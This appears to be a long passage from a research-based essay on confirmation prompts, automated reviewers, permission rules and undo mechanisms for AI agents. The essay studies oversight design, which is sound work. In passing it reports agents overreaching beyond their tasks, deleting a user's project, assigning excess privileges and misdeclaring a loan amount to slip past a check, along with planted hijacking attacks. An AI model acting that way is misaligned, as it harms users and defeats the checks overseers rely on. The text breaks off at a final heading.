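A developer who keeps a weak check should not use it to shift the blame to the user. The software should save the request exactly as the user saw it, along with her answer. If the traveller approved a purchase after reading that she would lose €240 by cancelling, it is fair to hold her to that choice. If the request showed her only "LIS-1840-B", the developer should bear the loss, because she had no chance to make that choice.

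## Measuring what the interruptions cost

Confirmation requests that help people catch mistakes usually take longer to read, which reduces the time the agent was supposed to save. The friction objection is that an agent can stop for approval so often that the user would do better without the agent. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) quote a software practitioner who complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something."

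That complaint covers several problems: the seconds spent answering, the time spent getting back into other work, the tasks that stall while the user is away, and the tasks she never hands over. A developer should measure each one separately, because a change that reduces one may not reduce the others.

### Seconds per answer

The agent's software can log the time between showing a request and receiving the answer. It should stop timing when the user switches to another window, so that it doesn't count a lunch break as time spent considering the request.

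If an agent asks 60 times a day and the user takes 8 seconds each time, she spends 8 minutes a day answering. But she can't check much in 8 seconds. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers took about 33 seconds per decision with the display that helped them catch the most bad actions. At that speed, 60 answers would take 33 minutes.

In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, people spent an average of 32 seconds per task on confirmation, which was 13% of the total time. Waiting for the agent to do the work took 78%.

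### Getting back to other work

A question can also break the user's concentration on something else. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Meyer and colleagues, in which programmers took 10 to 15 minutes to recover from an on-screen interruption during bug fixing and 30 to 60 minutes during architecture and security work. The table adds the bug-fixing times to the 8 minutes of answering.

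| Requests that interrupt other work | Recovery time | Daily total |
|---|---|---|
| None (she is watching the agent) | 0 | 8 minutes |
| 1 of 60 | 10–15 minutes | 18–23 minutes |
| 6 of 60 | 60–90 minutes | 68–98 minutes |
| 60 of 60 | 10–15 hours | More than 10 hours |

The last row is impossible in a working day, so multiplying a recovery time by the total number of prompts is not a sound way to estimate lost time. A quick yes-or-no question may also disrupt people less than the interruptions in Meyer and colleagues' study did, and people still get something done while they recover. *Souffleur* (2026) summarizes research finding that people finish interrupted work faster, but with more stress and effort. Counting minutes may therefore overstate the lost output, and it leaves out the stress.

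Even so, one badly timed question can take more of the user's time than answering all 60 prompts. Halving the number of prompts saves 4 minutes if the user is already watching, while combining six interruptions into two saves 40 to 60 minutes. At $60 an hour, a request costs 13 cents if she is watching and at least $10 if it interrupts a bug fix, so the $1 used for c in the earlier examples is realistic only as an average.

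To measure recovery, the developer can hold a random half of the non-urgent requests until the user reaches a break, then compare how long her other work takes on each schedule. Timing her first keystroke after an answer isn't enough, because she may type for several minutes before she remembers what she was doing.

### Tasks that stall while the user is away

If a user starts a job before an hour's lunch and the agent asks a question after two minutes, she may return to find that it has been idle for 58 minutes. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) reports that four of the five harnesses tested wait indefinitely for an answer. A harness could instead deny the request after a set time, which ends the wait but answers on the user's behalf. It could also send one reminder, but the task still stalls if she misses it.

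The developer can measure a stall as the time from the request to the answer, minus any time the agent spent on other parts of the task. The loss depends on when the user needed the result. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) found that developers of deployed agents most often set a maximum acceptable delay of minutes, and that only 5 of 20 detailed case studies needed real-time responses. Some agents handled requests in hourly or overnight batches. An overnight job can usually still finish on time after a ten-minute wait, but if the agent asks a question at 11 pm and nobody answers, the job could stall until morning. The Lisbon traveller might lose no working time and still pay €50 more because the fare rose while the assistant waited for her.

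An agent can disrupt users even when it asks nothing, because they can't be sure that no question will come. Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, interviewed 12 people who use agents every day. Ten often watched the agent to catch errors, though this tended to feel like wasted time. Eleven switched to another work task, which fragmented their attention. One said that a run might end "within five seconds, or like an hour." An agent that could say "I'll need your approval in about ten minutes" would let people leave with less worry, and the research in *Souffleur* suggests that a warning before an interruption also helps people resume their work faster.

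### Tasks the user never hands over

Tasks that the user decides to do herself don't appear in the agent's logs. One of Zhou and colleagues' participants said that if checking every step were necessary, "I'd rather do it myself." Suppose a user could delegate ten tasks a week and save 15 minutes on each, but does three of them herself to avoid the prompts. She loses 45 minutes a week, slightly more than the 40 minutes she would spend answering 60 requests a day for five days.

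Prompts can also encourage delegation. Of the 107 people who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permissions, 22.4% refused to give blanket permission and preferred to be asked each time. Some of them might delegate less to an agent that never asked.

The developer could find out which effect is larger by randomly assigning new users to different numbers of requests and counting the tasks they delegate over the following weeks. Asking people to remember what put them off is a poor substitute. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, asked 73 experienced users to recall a time when an agent had failed to meet their expectations. How often they mentioned each kind of failure was unrelated to how often they recognised it from a description.

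### Users who turn the prompts off

Many users respond to the interruptions by removing prompts. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. That share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Some rules allow any command (5%), and others allow interpreters such as Python (43%), which can run almost anything. Anthropic doesn't say whether the 5% and 43% refer to all active users or only to those with a rule. If they refer to all active users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule had let the agent run almost any command without asking.

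62% of users had bypassed the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions started with the prompts off. The 62% includes anyone who clicked it once for a harmless command, so the 25% is a better guide to how much work goes ahead without confirmation.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, of which 158 described confirmed harm and the rest described attacks or weaknesses. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking (nicknamed "YOLO mode"), and in 31 the prompt didn't tell the user enough to judge the action. Six reports involved both problems. In one case, a user of the coding agent Cursor turned off its delete protection to let it clear out duplicate files, and the agent later deleted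 90% of the project.

The 80 reports show that damage happens when prompts are off, but not that prompts would have prevented it. These reports make up 28% of the total, close to the 25% of Claude Code sessions that start without prompts. If a quarter of all sessions run without prompts, about a quarter of accidents would happen in them even if prompts had no effect. The two figures cover different products and periods, so they don't show that prompts are useless either. Settling this would require comparing how often damage occurs in sessions with and without prompts, on similar tasks.

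### Whether removing prompts gets more work done

Anthropic also reports that among its business customers, people who use automated review instead of prompts ship about 25% more pull requests (proposals to merge code into a project). Anthropic doesn't describe the comparison group, and removing prompts may not have caused the difference.

The users chose whether to adopt automated review, and those who did may already have been producing more code. People who give an agent the most work see the most prompts, so they have the strongest reason to switch. Teams with thorough automated tests may be both faster and more willing to let an agent run unattended. If Anthropic compared the same people before and after they switched, a better model released in between could explain some of the gain. The number of pull requests also rises when people split the same work into smaller pieces.

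Anthropic changed the default in August 2026 for most subscribers but not for large enterprise customers, which allows a better comparison. An analyst could compare how output changed in the two groups, classifying each account by the default it received rather than the mode its owner chose. Assigning the default at random would be better still, because enterprise customers differ from individual subscribers in other ways.

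### How often people want to be asked

No single number of prompts will suit everyone. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 47.7% of respondents said they read permission requests carefully and 20.6% said they approve by default. The same person may also want more checking in some situations than in others. In the survey, 30.8% are more careful at work than on personal projects, and 76.6% look more closely when an agent wants to write, delete or gain higher privileges. Most of Zhou and colleagues' 48 participants preferred checks during a task, but 7 wanted only one at the end. One participant wanted frequent checks for planning a trip but a single final check for groceries.

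People complain about both too many questions and too few. In 163,487 Reddit posts about agents, Mittal and colleagues identified 6,623 failures, including 81 in which an agent asked needlessly and 276 in which it took a consequential step without asking. Their study participants rated needless asking among the least serious of 23 kinds of failure, at 1.93 out of 5. But people post about what upsets them most, and only 14 to 17 participants rated each kind. A rating of one needless question is also weak evidence of how burdensome 60 a day would be.

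An agent could try to learn how often each user wants to be asked. In *PrefIx*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) define three such preferences: confirm every action, confirm a group of related actions once, or never confirm. They tested four models on these and 28 other preferences about how an agent should behave. The models' average score for matching a user's preferences rose by 18.5% when they could see a sample of that user's earlier interactions. A language model played every user, so the result shows that agents can pick up preferences written into a simulation, but not how many real people hold each one.

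Learning this from behaviour also creates another inferred preference that may be wrong, and Salerno and colleagues advise against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference. Letting the user choose a setting is safer.

### Phone permissions and cookie notices

Software has annoyed people with requests for consent before. Salerno and colleagues cite studies of Android phones in which people paid little attention to permission requests and understood them poorly. Research on security warnings found that repeated exposure makes people pay less attention to them. Cookie notices spread because European law requires consent for most tracking, and a visitor who only wants to read an article has good reason to click whatever closes the notice fastest.

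Agents could make this problem worse. A phone app usually requests camera access once and keeps the answer, so the number of prompts is limited. An agent keeps generating new commands, and Zhong and colleagues describe sessions with hundreds of prompts.

### Replies to the friction objection

Much of the friction comes from unnecessary prompts. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform for scientific computing that lets agents edit files in the user's project folders without asking. Agents must ask before writing elsewhere in the user's home folder, where changing their own settings could give them more permissions. They must also ask before submitting a computing job, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands. A user who is tired of trivial questions can therefore silence them and keep the important ones. The developers don't report how many prompts this design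 removed.

Better timing helps too. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* cites a study of 65 people in which 90% preferred a programming assistant that took account of what they were doing, compared with 47% for a version that was always active.

Some delay is useful. Pu and colleagues cite research in which deliberate slowdowns encouraged people to reflect and rely less on automation. But a pause can only help when there is something to think about. It gives the traveller time to remember her daughter before buying a €240 ticket, but doesn't help before listing the files in a folder. In Zhou and colleagues' survey, 77% disagreed that the checks disrupted their flow. But the participants were in a 15-minute session with no other work to return to, so the result doesn't rule out the recovery times in the table.

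Finally, confirmation prompts don't protect users who turn them off, which is a reason to ask less often. Suppose an agent asks about every action, users turn the prompts off in a quarter of sessions, and they catch 13.6% of unwanted actions in the rest. The prompts then stop 10.2% of unwanted actions overall. A shorter list of actions that need confirmation might persuade everyone to leave the prompts on and raise the catch rate for those actions to 17%, the level Anthropic's testers reached early in a session, before their attention fell. The shorter list would then prevent more harm as long as the actions on it account for more than 60% of the total harm.

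## Replacing individual prompts with rules, automated review and undo

If an agent asks the user to confirm fewer actions, the system needs another way to handle mistakes in the actions it doesn't ask about. The user can write rules in advance, a second model can review each action, software can predict how the user would have answered, or the system can let the user undo what the agent did.

### Standing rules in an experiment

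A standing rule saves the user from answering the same question again, and she can write it when she isn't busy with something else. In August 2026, Ting Yan tested whether such rules also protect people, in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* The 113 participants, who had no professional software background, supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions. Eleven were part of the assigned tasks, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass, reading the user's private messages or posting publicly that she was travelling.

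Each participant used one of three designs. In the first, 34 people approved or refused every action. In the second, 44 people used an automated reviewer that let eight actions run and referred the other ten to the participant, including all seven overreach actions. In the third, 35 people first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five harmless actions, such as adding the trip to the calendar, fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

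| | Approve every action | Automated reviewer | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on decisions and rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Approval rate when a prompt showed overreach | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

After statistical adjustment, user-written rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approving every action (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the automated reviewer, but that difference was not reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The time saved was also too small to be reliable, although it would probably grow over a longer period because people write the rules only once.

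The main problem was that people chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. They chose "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. As a result, 199 of the 245 overreach actions in this group still triggered prompts, and people approved 133 of them. Only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. The "never" rules blocked 31 overreach actions, but also 11 actions that the tasks required.

### Why people may have approved more overreach

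Part of the difference in approval rates could come from who saw the prompts. People who hate having an assistant read their messages may have chosen "never", leaving only more relaxed people to decide. But this can't explain the weaker protection overall. Of all overreach actions, including those the rules blocked, 60.4% ran in the group with rules, compared with 40.3% among people asked to approve each action.

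Approval fatigue is also an unlikely explanation, because people with rules saw fewer prompts than people who approved everything. The smaller number of prompts can't be the whole reason either, since people with the automated reviewer saw about as few and approved much less. Perhaps choosing "ask" made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk, but that can't be tested with Yan's data. The data do show that people didn't always stick to their earlier answers. Participants approved 24 of the 56 overreach actions that they had said the assistant should never take and that later came up as prompts.

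But an approval in this study isn't always a mistake. A user who reads "Add $12 travel insurance to your trip" and says yes has authorized it, even though it wasn't part of the task. Of the people who approved every action, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, which few would consider harmful. The experiment is therefore a better measure of how firmly people hold an agent to its original task than of how much harm they let through.

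The day was also imaginary, took about 11 minutes and put nobody's money at risk. Of the 35 people who wrote rules, Yan recruited 19 after random assignment had ended, but leaving those 19 out widened the gap to 25.0 points. The four categories were also broad. "Spend money" covered both the necessary ride and the lounge pass, so neither "allow" nor "never" suited both. Breadth isn't the only reason people chose "ask", though. Both actions in the private-information category were overreach, but 23 of the 35 people chose "ask" for it because they couldn't have known which actions would come up.

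### Writing rules that settle something

The experiment is evidence against broad rules that mostly require the agent to ask, and much weaker evidence against specific ones. "Ask me about spending" leaves the Lisbon traveller with the same decisions as before, while "pay for seats up to €10 per trip" and "never post about my travels" settle them in advance. Yan suggests that a system could detect repeated approvals and propose a narrower rule for the user to confirm, such as allowing messages to one particular recipient. An interface could also show the traveller examples of the decisions an "ask" rule will send back to her, and estimate how often it will do so.

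A decisive rule works only if the software can identify which actions it covers. Yan had a language model sort 120 tools by their names and descriptions, then simulated a "never" rule for each kind of action. The rules failed to stop 14% of the tools they should have blocked and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Sending the model's uncertain cases to the user cut the share of missed tools to 11% but raised the share wrongly stopped to 7%. A developer who offers a "never" rule should check by hand which tools it blocks.

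Rules also accumulate and can overlap. In *AC4A* (2026), a permission system for agents, removing one permission may leave the same access open through another. A traveller who stops sharing her October calendar might not realise that an older rule still shares the whole year, so the software should show her what the agent can still access after each change.

### How a second model reviews actions

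An automated reviewer judges each action when the agent proposes it, so the user doesn't have to anticipate it. Claude Code's auto mode lets through actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file. It also lets the agent edit files in the current project, because version control keeps a record of those edits that the user can inspect later. The remaining actions go to a fast filter that leans towards blocking. If the filter flags an action, a slower check reasons about it and decides whether to allow it.

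When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software hands the decision to the user.

Anthropic published error rates for this design in March 2026. On 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, the fast filter alone would have blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions. Adding the slower check reduced that to 0.4%. But the slower check also cleared some actions that the filter had been right to flag, so the share of 52 real overreaching actions that got through rose from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the true figure could be from about 9% to 30%.

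Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are dangerous.

| | Ordinary actions blocked, of 9,990 | Dangerous actions missed, of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 849 | 0.7 |
| Fast filter and slower check | 40 | 1.7 |

The slower check prevents about 800 needless blocks but lets one more dangerous action through. About 48 blocks remain, and only about 8 of them stop a dangerous action. After a needless block, though, the agent usually tries again without the user having to do anything. A person with the 13.6% catch rate of Anthropic's testers would have to answer 10,000 prompts to stop one or two of the ten dangerous actions.

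Automated review is therefore the better choice for a long series of technical commands. It isn't enough where a single miss would be a disaster, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

The error rates also apply only to coding. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans, but it has not published equivalent figures for errands such as booking travel, where the reviewer would have to recognise an unwanted hotel booking instead of an unwanted deletion.

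### Review inside a sandbox

OpenAI combines automated review with a sandbox, which is software that restricts which files and networks an agent can reach. Its coding agent, Codex, works freely inside the sandbox and needs approval to do anything outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical set of 10,000 actions within OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, and a separate agent reviewed the other 720 and refused 7. Codex found a safer alternative in 4 of the refused cases and stopped to ask the user in the other 3.

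With manual approval, the same work would have produced 720 prompts. The number of decisions stayed low mainly because the sandbox settled 93% of the actions before any model had to judge them. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation calls the feature "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because turning it on doesn't give Codex access to more folders or to the network.

The reviewer refused 90.3% of overreaching actions in a synthetic test. Trębacz and colleagues caution that it offers no guarantees and that developers shouldn't rely on it to protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions. Limiting what the agent can access protects better against that threat than having another model review its proposed actions.

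### The reviewer has to infer what the user authorized

A second model still has to guess what the user wants. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a programmer might write "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the reviewer might take this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. It might also treat one earlier approval as permission for all similar actions. Anthropic tried to correct this by rewriting the reviewer's instructions, but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

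Part of the difficulty is choosing what to show the reviewer. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It did worse on overreaching actions when Anthropic added the agent's text and tool results. With only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

Such a reviewer is best at comparing an action with a written request. In one internal case, an Anthropic employee asked for read-only access to billing records, Claude tried to assign a role with full administrative control, and the reviewer caught the mismatch. It could also detect that the Lisbon traveller never asked for a non-refundable fare. A reviewer can therefore replace her judgment of what she authorized, but not her knowledge of her own life, such as the Tuesday childcare she never wrote down.

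### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared auto mode with manual approval in real use, using coding sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. The sessions came from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 2.4% of flagged auto-mode sessions and 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval.

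This is better evidence than a test with planted commands in one respect, because the harm was real and people's own projects were at stake. But the percentages depend on how many sessions the safety system flagged. Suppose manual approval and auto mode each led to 63 seriously harmful sessions out of 10,000. If the system flagged 1,000 of the manual sessions and about 2,600 of the auto-mode ones, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the two modes were equally safe. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it flagged in each group. Users also chose their own mode, so people doing riskier work may have preferred manual approval.

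Protection against hijacking is even harder to credit to the reviewer. In an outside evaluation of 72 planted attacks, each repeated ten times, none succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. But even without the reviewer, only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so there were almost no successful attacks for it to prevent.

### Predicting the user's answer

An agent can also avoid a prompt by predicting the user's answer from their past decisions. Wu, Yang and colleagues, in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 people which personal data an assistant could share with various tools. They then gave a language model each person's earlier answers, along with predictions based on people who had answered similarly. The model predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly.

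People had allowed sharing in 69% of the decisions, so a program that always allowed it would have been right 69% of the time. With no history for a user, the predictor was right 66.9% of the time, which is slightly worse. One to four earlier scenarios raised its accuracy by 10.8 percentage points.

The errors that matter most are those where the predictor allows a request the user would refuse. It predicted permission for 15.2% of the requests people had refused. In 1,000 requests with the same mix of answers, it would share data against the user's wishes about 47 times. Restricting it to its most confident predictions raised its accuracy to 94.4%, but those predictions covered only about a quarter of requests, and the user would have to answer the rest.

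The predictor was weakest on sensitive data. Its predictions about payment details were right 59.1% of the time, and it withheld those details in 87.5% of the cases where people would have shared them. An assistant that relied on it would usually withhold the traveller's card details from the airline, which is safe but would leave her flight to Lisbon unbooked.

Real decisions may be harder to predict than those in the test, which included only answers of "always share" or "never share" and left out the cases where people wanted to decide each time. Wu and colleagues found that people became less willing to grant permission after an agent made a mistake, so their earlier choices would overstate what they now allow. A predicted "yes" is still an inferred preference, not authorization, and the user can't correct it unless she can see it. Michael and Roesner found two proposed systems that update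 their rules from the user's choices without giving her a way to prevent or reverse the update.

A predictor can still help the user by drafting an answer or sorting requests. *Janus* (Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for comparing ways to involve users in permission decisions, and reports tests of six permission assistants in three scenarios with three simulated users. User input could make the agent considerably more secure, and AI help with decisions could reduce the user's effort, but no design was best in every case. One assistant turned a single decision into a broader rule, though according to Yan's account of the results, a rule that suited one case didn't always suit a later one. Because the users were simulated, the results don't show how real people would respond to each assistant.

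### Asking only when the action doesn't match the request

Software can also try to limit confirmation prompts to cases where something looks wrong. InferAct, a method from *Preemptive Detection and Correction of Misaligned Actions in LLM Agents* (Fang, Zhu and Gurevych, 2024), runs only before actions that a developer has listed as critical, such as clicking "Buy Now". It first prompts a language model to infer from the agent's actions what task the agent seems to be performing, then prompts the model to judge whether completing that task would fulfil the user's request. If not, the software alerts the user. In one example, InferAct detected that the agent had selected custom-sized blackout shades when the user wanted shades measuring 66 by 66 inches.

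InferAct did better than the alternatives in eight of nine combinations of task and model. On the shopping task, its best version scored 0.62 out of 1 on a measure that counts both wrong and right purchases, compared with 0.49 for the best alternative using the same model. About one alert in four was false. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones would probably do better.

The method's main limitation is that it assumes a clear and complete request, and a better model wouldn't change that. Any flight that arrives in time fulfils "get me to the Lisbon conference", including a non-refundable one on the wrong evening, so nothing would prompt InferAct to alert the traveller. The method suits cases where the user has specified what she wants and the agent may get it wrong, but it does little about preferences the agent has had to guess.

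### Making mistakes reversible

Rules, reviewers and predictors are all meant to prevent mistakes. The alternative is to let the agent act and make its mistakes easy to reverse. This requires no estimate of how likely the agent is to be right, and it also works against a misaligned agent, as long as the agent can't disable the undo mechanism. It depends on people being able to undo an action and to work out afterwards what happened. Salerno and colleagues found that software practitioners care about both.

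Undo also depends on the user noticing the mistake in time, so it is worth nothing to someone who never reads the assistant's reports. Suppose an assistant books a hotel room for a traveller, and there is a 5% chance that she doesn't want it. An unwanted booking costs her $400 if she doesn't cancel it and $5 if she does. If she notices half of the unwanted bookings in time, her expected loss is 0.05 × (0.5 × $400 + 0.5 × $5), or about $10. If the assistant instead asked first, and each question cost her $1 and caught half of the unwanted bookings, her expected loss would be $1 + 0.05 × 0.5 × $400, or $11. The two are nearly equal, but undo doesn't keep the agent waiting for an answer.

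**Trash folders** work for deletion if the agent can't empty the trash or delete files another way, and if items stay there long enough for people to notice they're missing. Someone who opens her tax records once a year won't notice a missing receipt within 30 days. Version control does the same job for code, but it can restore only recorded versions, so Claude Code's reviewer checks for unrecorded work before allowing a command that could discard it.

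**Delayed sending** gives the user time to cancel. Yan suggests a short countdown, after which the action goes ahead automatically. Unlike a normal confirmation, a countdown lets the action run if the user doesn't respond, so a ten-minute delay won't help if she is asleep. The software could wait to start the countdown until she next picks up her phone. A delay suits a routine message to a colleague better than an email accepting a place on a panel, which would commit her if she missed the countdown.

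**Spending caps** limit the total loss however often the agent is wrong, though they don't reverse anything. The cap has to cover the whole trip and take each amount from a source the agent doesn't control. *Janus: Evidence-Before-Effect Sagas* (2026) shows why, using a system unrelated to the permission test of the same name. When a language model's instructions left out its lending limit, it approved six oversized loans. A fixed check outside the model refused all six, but it relied on the loan amount the model declared. When the model declared too low an amount, the system paid. A card with a limit set by the bank avoids this problem, but a €260 cap still wouldn't stop the assistant from buying the wrong €240 ticket.

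**Trial runs** show the user the result of an action before it takes effect, whereas plan approval gives her only a description. The agent can work on a copy of a folder, or list the 1,340 emails it would delete and point out that 12 are from her accountant. But a copy protects the user only if it resembles the original, and the practice inbox in which Summer Yue's agent behaved well was much smaller than her real one. Fang and colleagues similarly note that it is hard to simulate something as complex as web shopping. An agent can test a change to a spreadsheet far more realistically than a purchase from an airline.

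### What nobody can undo

Undo does not help once other people have read the information or changed their plans, or once a deadline has passed. Some actions are reversible only for a while. The assistant can cancel a hotel reservation without a fee and book again, but only until the hotel sells its last room. Several reversible steps can also together cause a permanent loss. The assistant might move the only copy of a document to the trash, then turn on a setting that empties the trash every night. Software that checks each step separately would allow both, so a developer should treat any action that shortens or removes the user's chance to undo as irreversible.

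### Matching substitutes to actions

| Kind of action | Best substitute for a prompt | What it needs | When the agent should still ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated messages or payments to the same recipient | A narrow "allow" rule | Software that checks the recipient and the amount | The recipient, amount or purpose is new |
| Actions the user never wants, such as public posts | A "never" rule | A checked list of every tool that can do it | Never, unless she changes the rule |
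| Long series of technical commands | Automated review inside a sandbox | Error rates measured on the same kind of work | A single miss would be a disaster |
| Purchases from a detailed request | A check of the purchase against the request | A request that states every important detail | The agent has had to guess a detail |
| Sharing ordinary personal data | A predicted answer that the user can see and correct | A history of her decisions | The data is sensitive or the prediction is uncertain |
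| Deleting files or emails | A trash folder | An agent that can't empty it | The deletion would be permanent |
| Routine messages | Delayed sending | A user who is there to cancel | The message commits her or reveals something new |
| Small purchases | A cap on total spending | A limit that the bank or payment service enforces | The purchase would exceed the cap |
| Changes to many files or emails at once | A trial run on a copy | A copy that closely resembles the original | She hasn't looked at the result |
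| Large non-refundable purchases and commitments to other people | None | A confirmation request that states the consequence | Every time, unless her own request already names the exact action and its risk |

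## Deciding when to relax the requirement

A confirmation requirement that suits a new assistant may be a nuisance a year later. It makes sense to relax the requirement when people understand the system better. That could mean understanding the user, the model or the people who approve its actions, and each affects the decision differently.

### What better understanding changes

Better knowledge of the user raises p, the chance that she wants the action. Suppose the traveller explains how she chooses fares, and p for a $400 non-refundable ticket rises from 95% to 99%. The expected loss from buying without asking falls from $20 to $4, which is still more than the $1 a question costs. What the agent learns about fares may not apply to hotels or meetings, and it doesn't give the agent permission to act without asking.

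Understanding the model better doesn't change p, but it gives people more reason to believe p and to believe that the agent will ask when it should. Closer study can also show that people trusted the model too much.

By learning more about reviewers, the developer can measure d, the share of the agent's mistakes that they catch. The value of d doesn't affect how often the agent is wrong, but it determines how useful it is to ask for confirmation and how strongly past approvals count as evidence that the agent is reliable. If reviewers catch most mistakes, a long run of approvals is good evidence for dropping the confirmation question, but the question also prevents more harm while it remains in place.

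### How many clean cases are enough

If an agent makes unwanted purchases at a rate q, the chance that n independent purchases include none is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for q gives:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

So if auditors check n cases and find no error, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/n.

For the $400 ticket and the $1 question, the tolerable error rate is 1/400, or 0.25%. Below that rate, acting alone costs the user less on average than asking, even if she would catch every mistake when asked. Showing that the agent's error rate is below 0.25% takes 3/0.0025 = 1,200 audited cases without an error. If each question interrupted her work and cost her $10, the tolerable rate would be 2.5%, and 120 cases would be enough.

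In an audited case, someone has found out whether the user wanted the purchase, for example by going over the details with her a few days later. Auditors should sample from all the agent's proposals, because a list of completed purchases leaves out the mistaken proposals she rejected.

Approvals are much weaker evidence. If reviewers catch 13.6% of mistakes, as the testers in Anthropic's coding study did, an agent with an error rate of q will receive a justified refusal in only 0.136q of cases. Showing that q is below 0.25% then takes 3/(0.136 × 0.0025), or about 8,800 approvals without one justified refusal. The testers' true catch rate could be two percentage points higher or lower, so the number of approvals needed could be anywhere from about 7,700 to 10,300. With a request that helped people catch 75.8% of mistakes, about 1,600 would be enough.

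| Loss from one mistake | Tolerable error rate | Audited cases needed, with no error | Approvals needed at a 13.6% catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 5% | 60 | 440 |
| $400 | 0.25% | 1,200 | 8,800 |
| $10,000 | 0.01% | 30,000 | 220,000 |

A frequent traveller who takes ten trips a year would need 120 years to test the assistant on the 1,200 tickets in the first row, so that evidence has to come from many users. The average error rate across those users may hide a group for whom the agent does badly. If one audited purchase in ten was for a new user, the audit includes only 120 such purchases, which is too few to show that the error rate for new users is below 2.5%.

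The audit can continue after one error. With one error in n cases, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 4.7/n, so the audit needs about 1,900 cases to reach 0.25%. The developer should set the number of cases and allowed errors in advance, because a bad agent will eventually pass an error-free test if the audit restarts after every error. Good agents will also often fail the error-free test. An agent with a true error rate of 0.1%, well below the limit, has only a 30% chance of completing 1,200 cases without an error.

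These numbers are for a developer choosing a default for other people. A user may reasonably accept more risk with her own money and turn off the confirmation questions after ten good trips.

### Dropping a prompt that catches nothing

A developer needs less evidence to remove a confirmation prompt than to trust the agent. If reviewers catch 13.6% of mistakes, asking about the $400 ticket is worth less than $1 once the agent's error rate falls below about 1.8%. About 160 audited cases with no errors would justify removing the prompt, although the agent could still be buying an unwanted ticket once in every 54 purchases, an average loss of about $7 per purchase.

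The same gap appears in approvals. If those reviewers approve 1,200 purchases without one justified refusal, the developer knows that the prompt isn't worth keeping, but it takes 8,800 such approvals to show that the agent can safely buy the tickets alone. If reviewers never catch a wrong ticket, the prompt is worthless even when half the tickets are wrong, and no number of approvals provides evidence about the agent. The developer can remove the prompt, but then has to add a better check or stop letting the agent buy the tickets.

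### How users extend trust

Users don't wait for audits. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published in February, reports how people's use of Claude Code changed with experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions rose as well, from 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to about 9% among experienced ones. (A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

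Anthropic thinks these figures show users changing how they supervise the agent. New users approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but the extra interruptions are only weak evidence of vigilance. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users were supplying missing technical context or a correction in 32% of cases. In another 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone. An agent that works without pausing for approval also gives the user more opportunity to interrupt. And people who reach 750 sessions liked the agent enough to stay, so some of them may have been more trusting from the start.

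Interrupting an agent cannot recall an email it has already sent, and users seem to recognise this. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), 20 students rated the agent OpenClaw on five tasks, and their trust varied by task. Drafting email was the only task for which their wish to approve the agent's actions clearly exceeded their trust in it. The sample is small, but the result supports relaxing confirmation for one kind of action at a time rather than for everything the agent does.

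### Skipping the question after earlier successes

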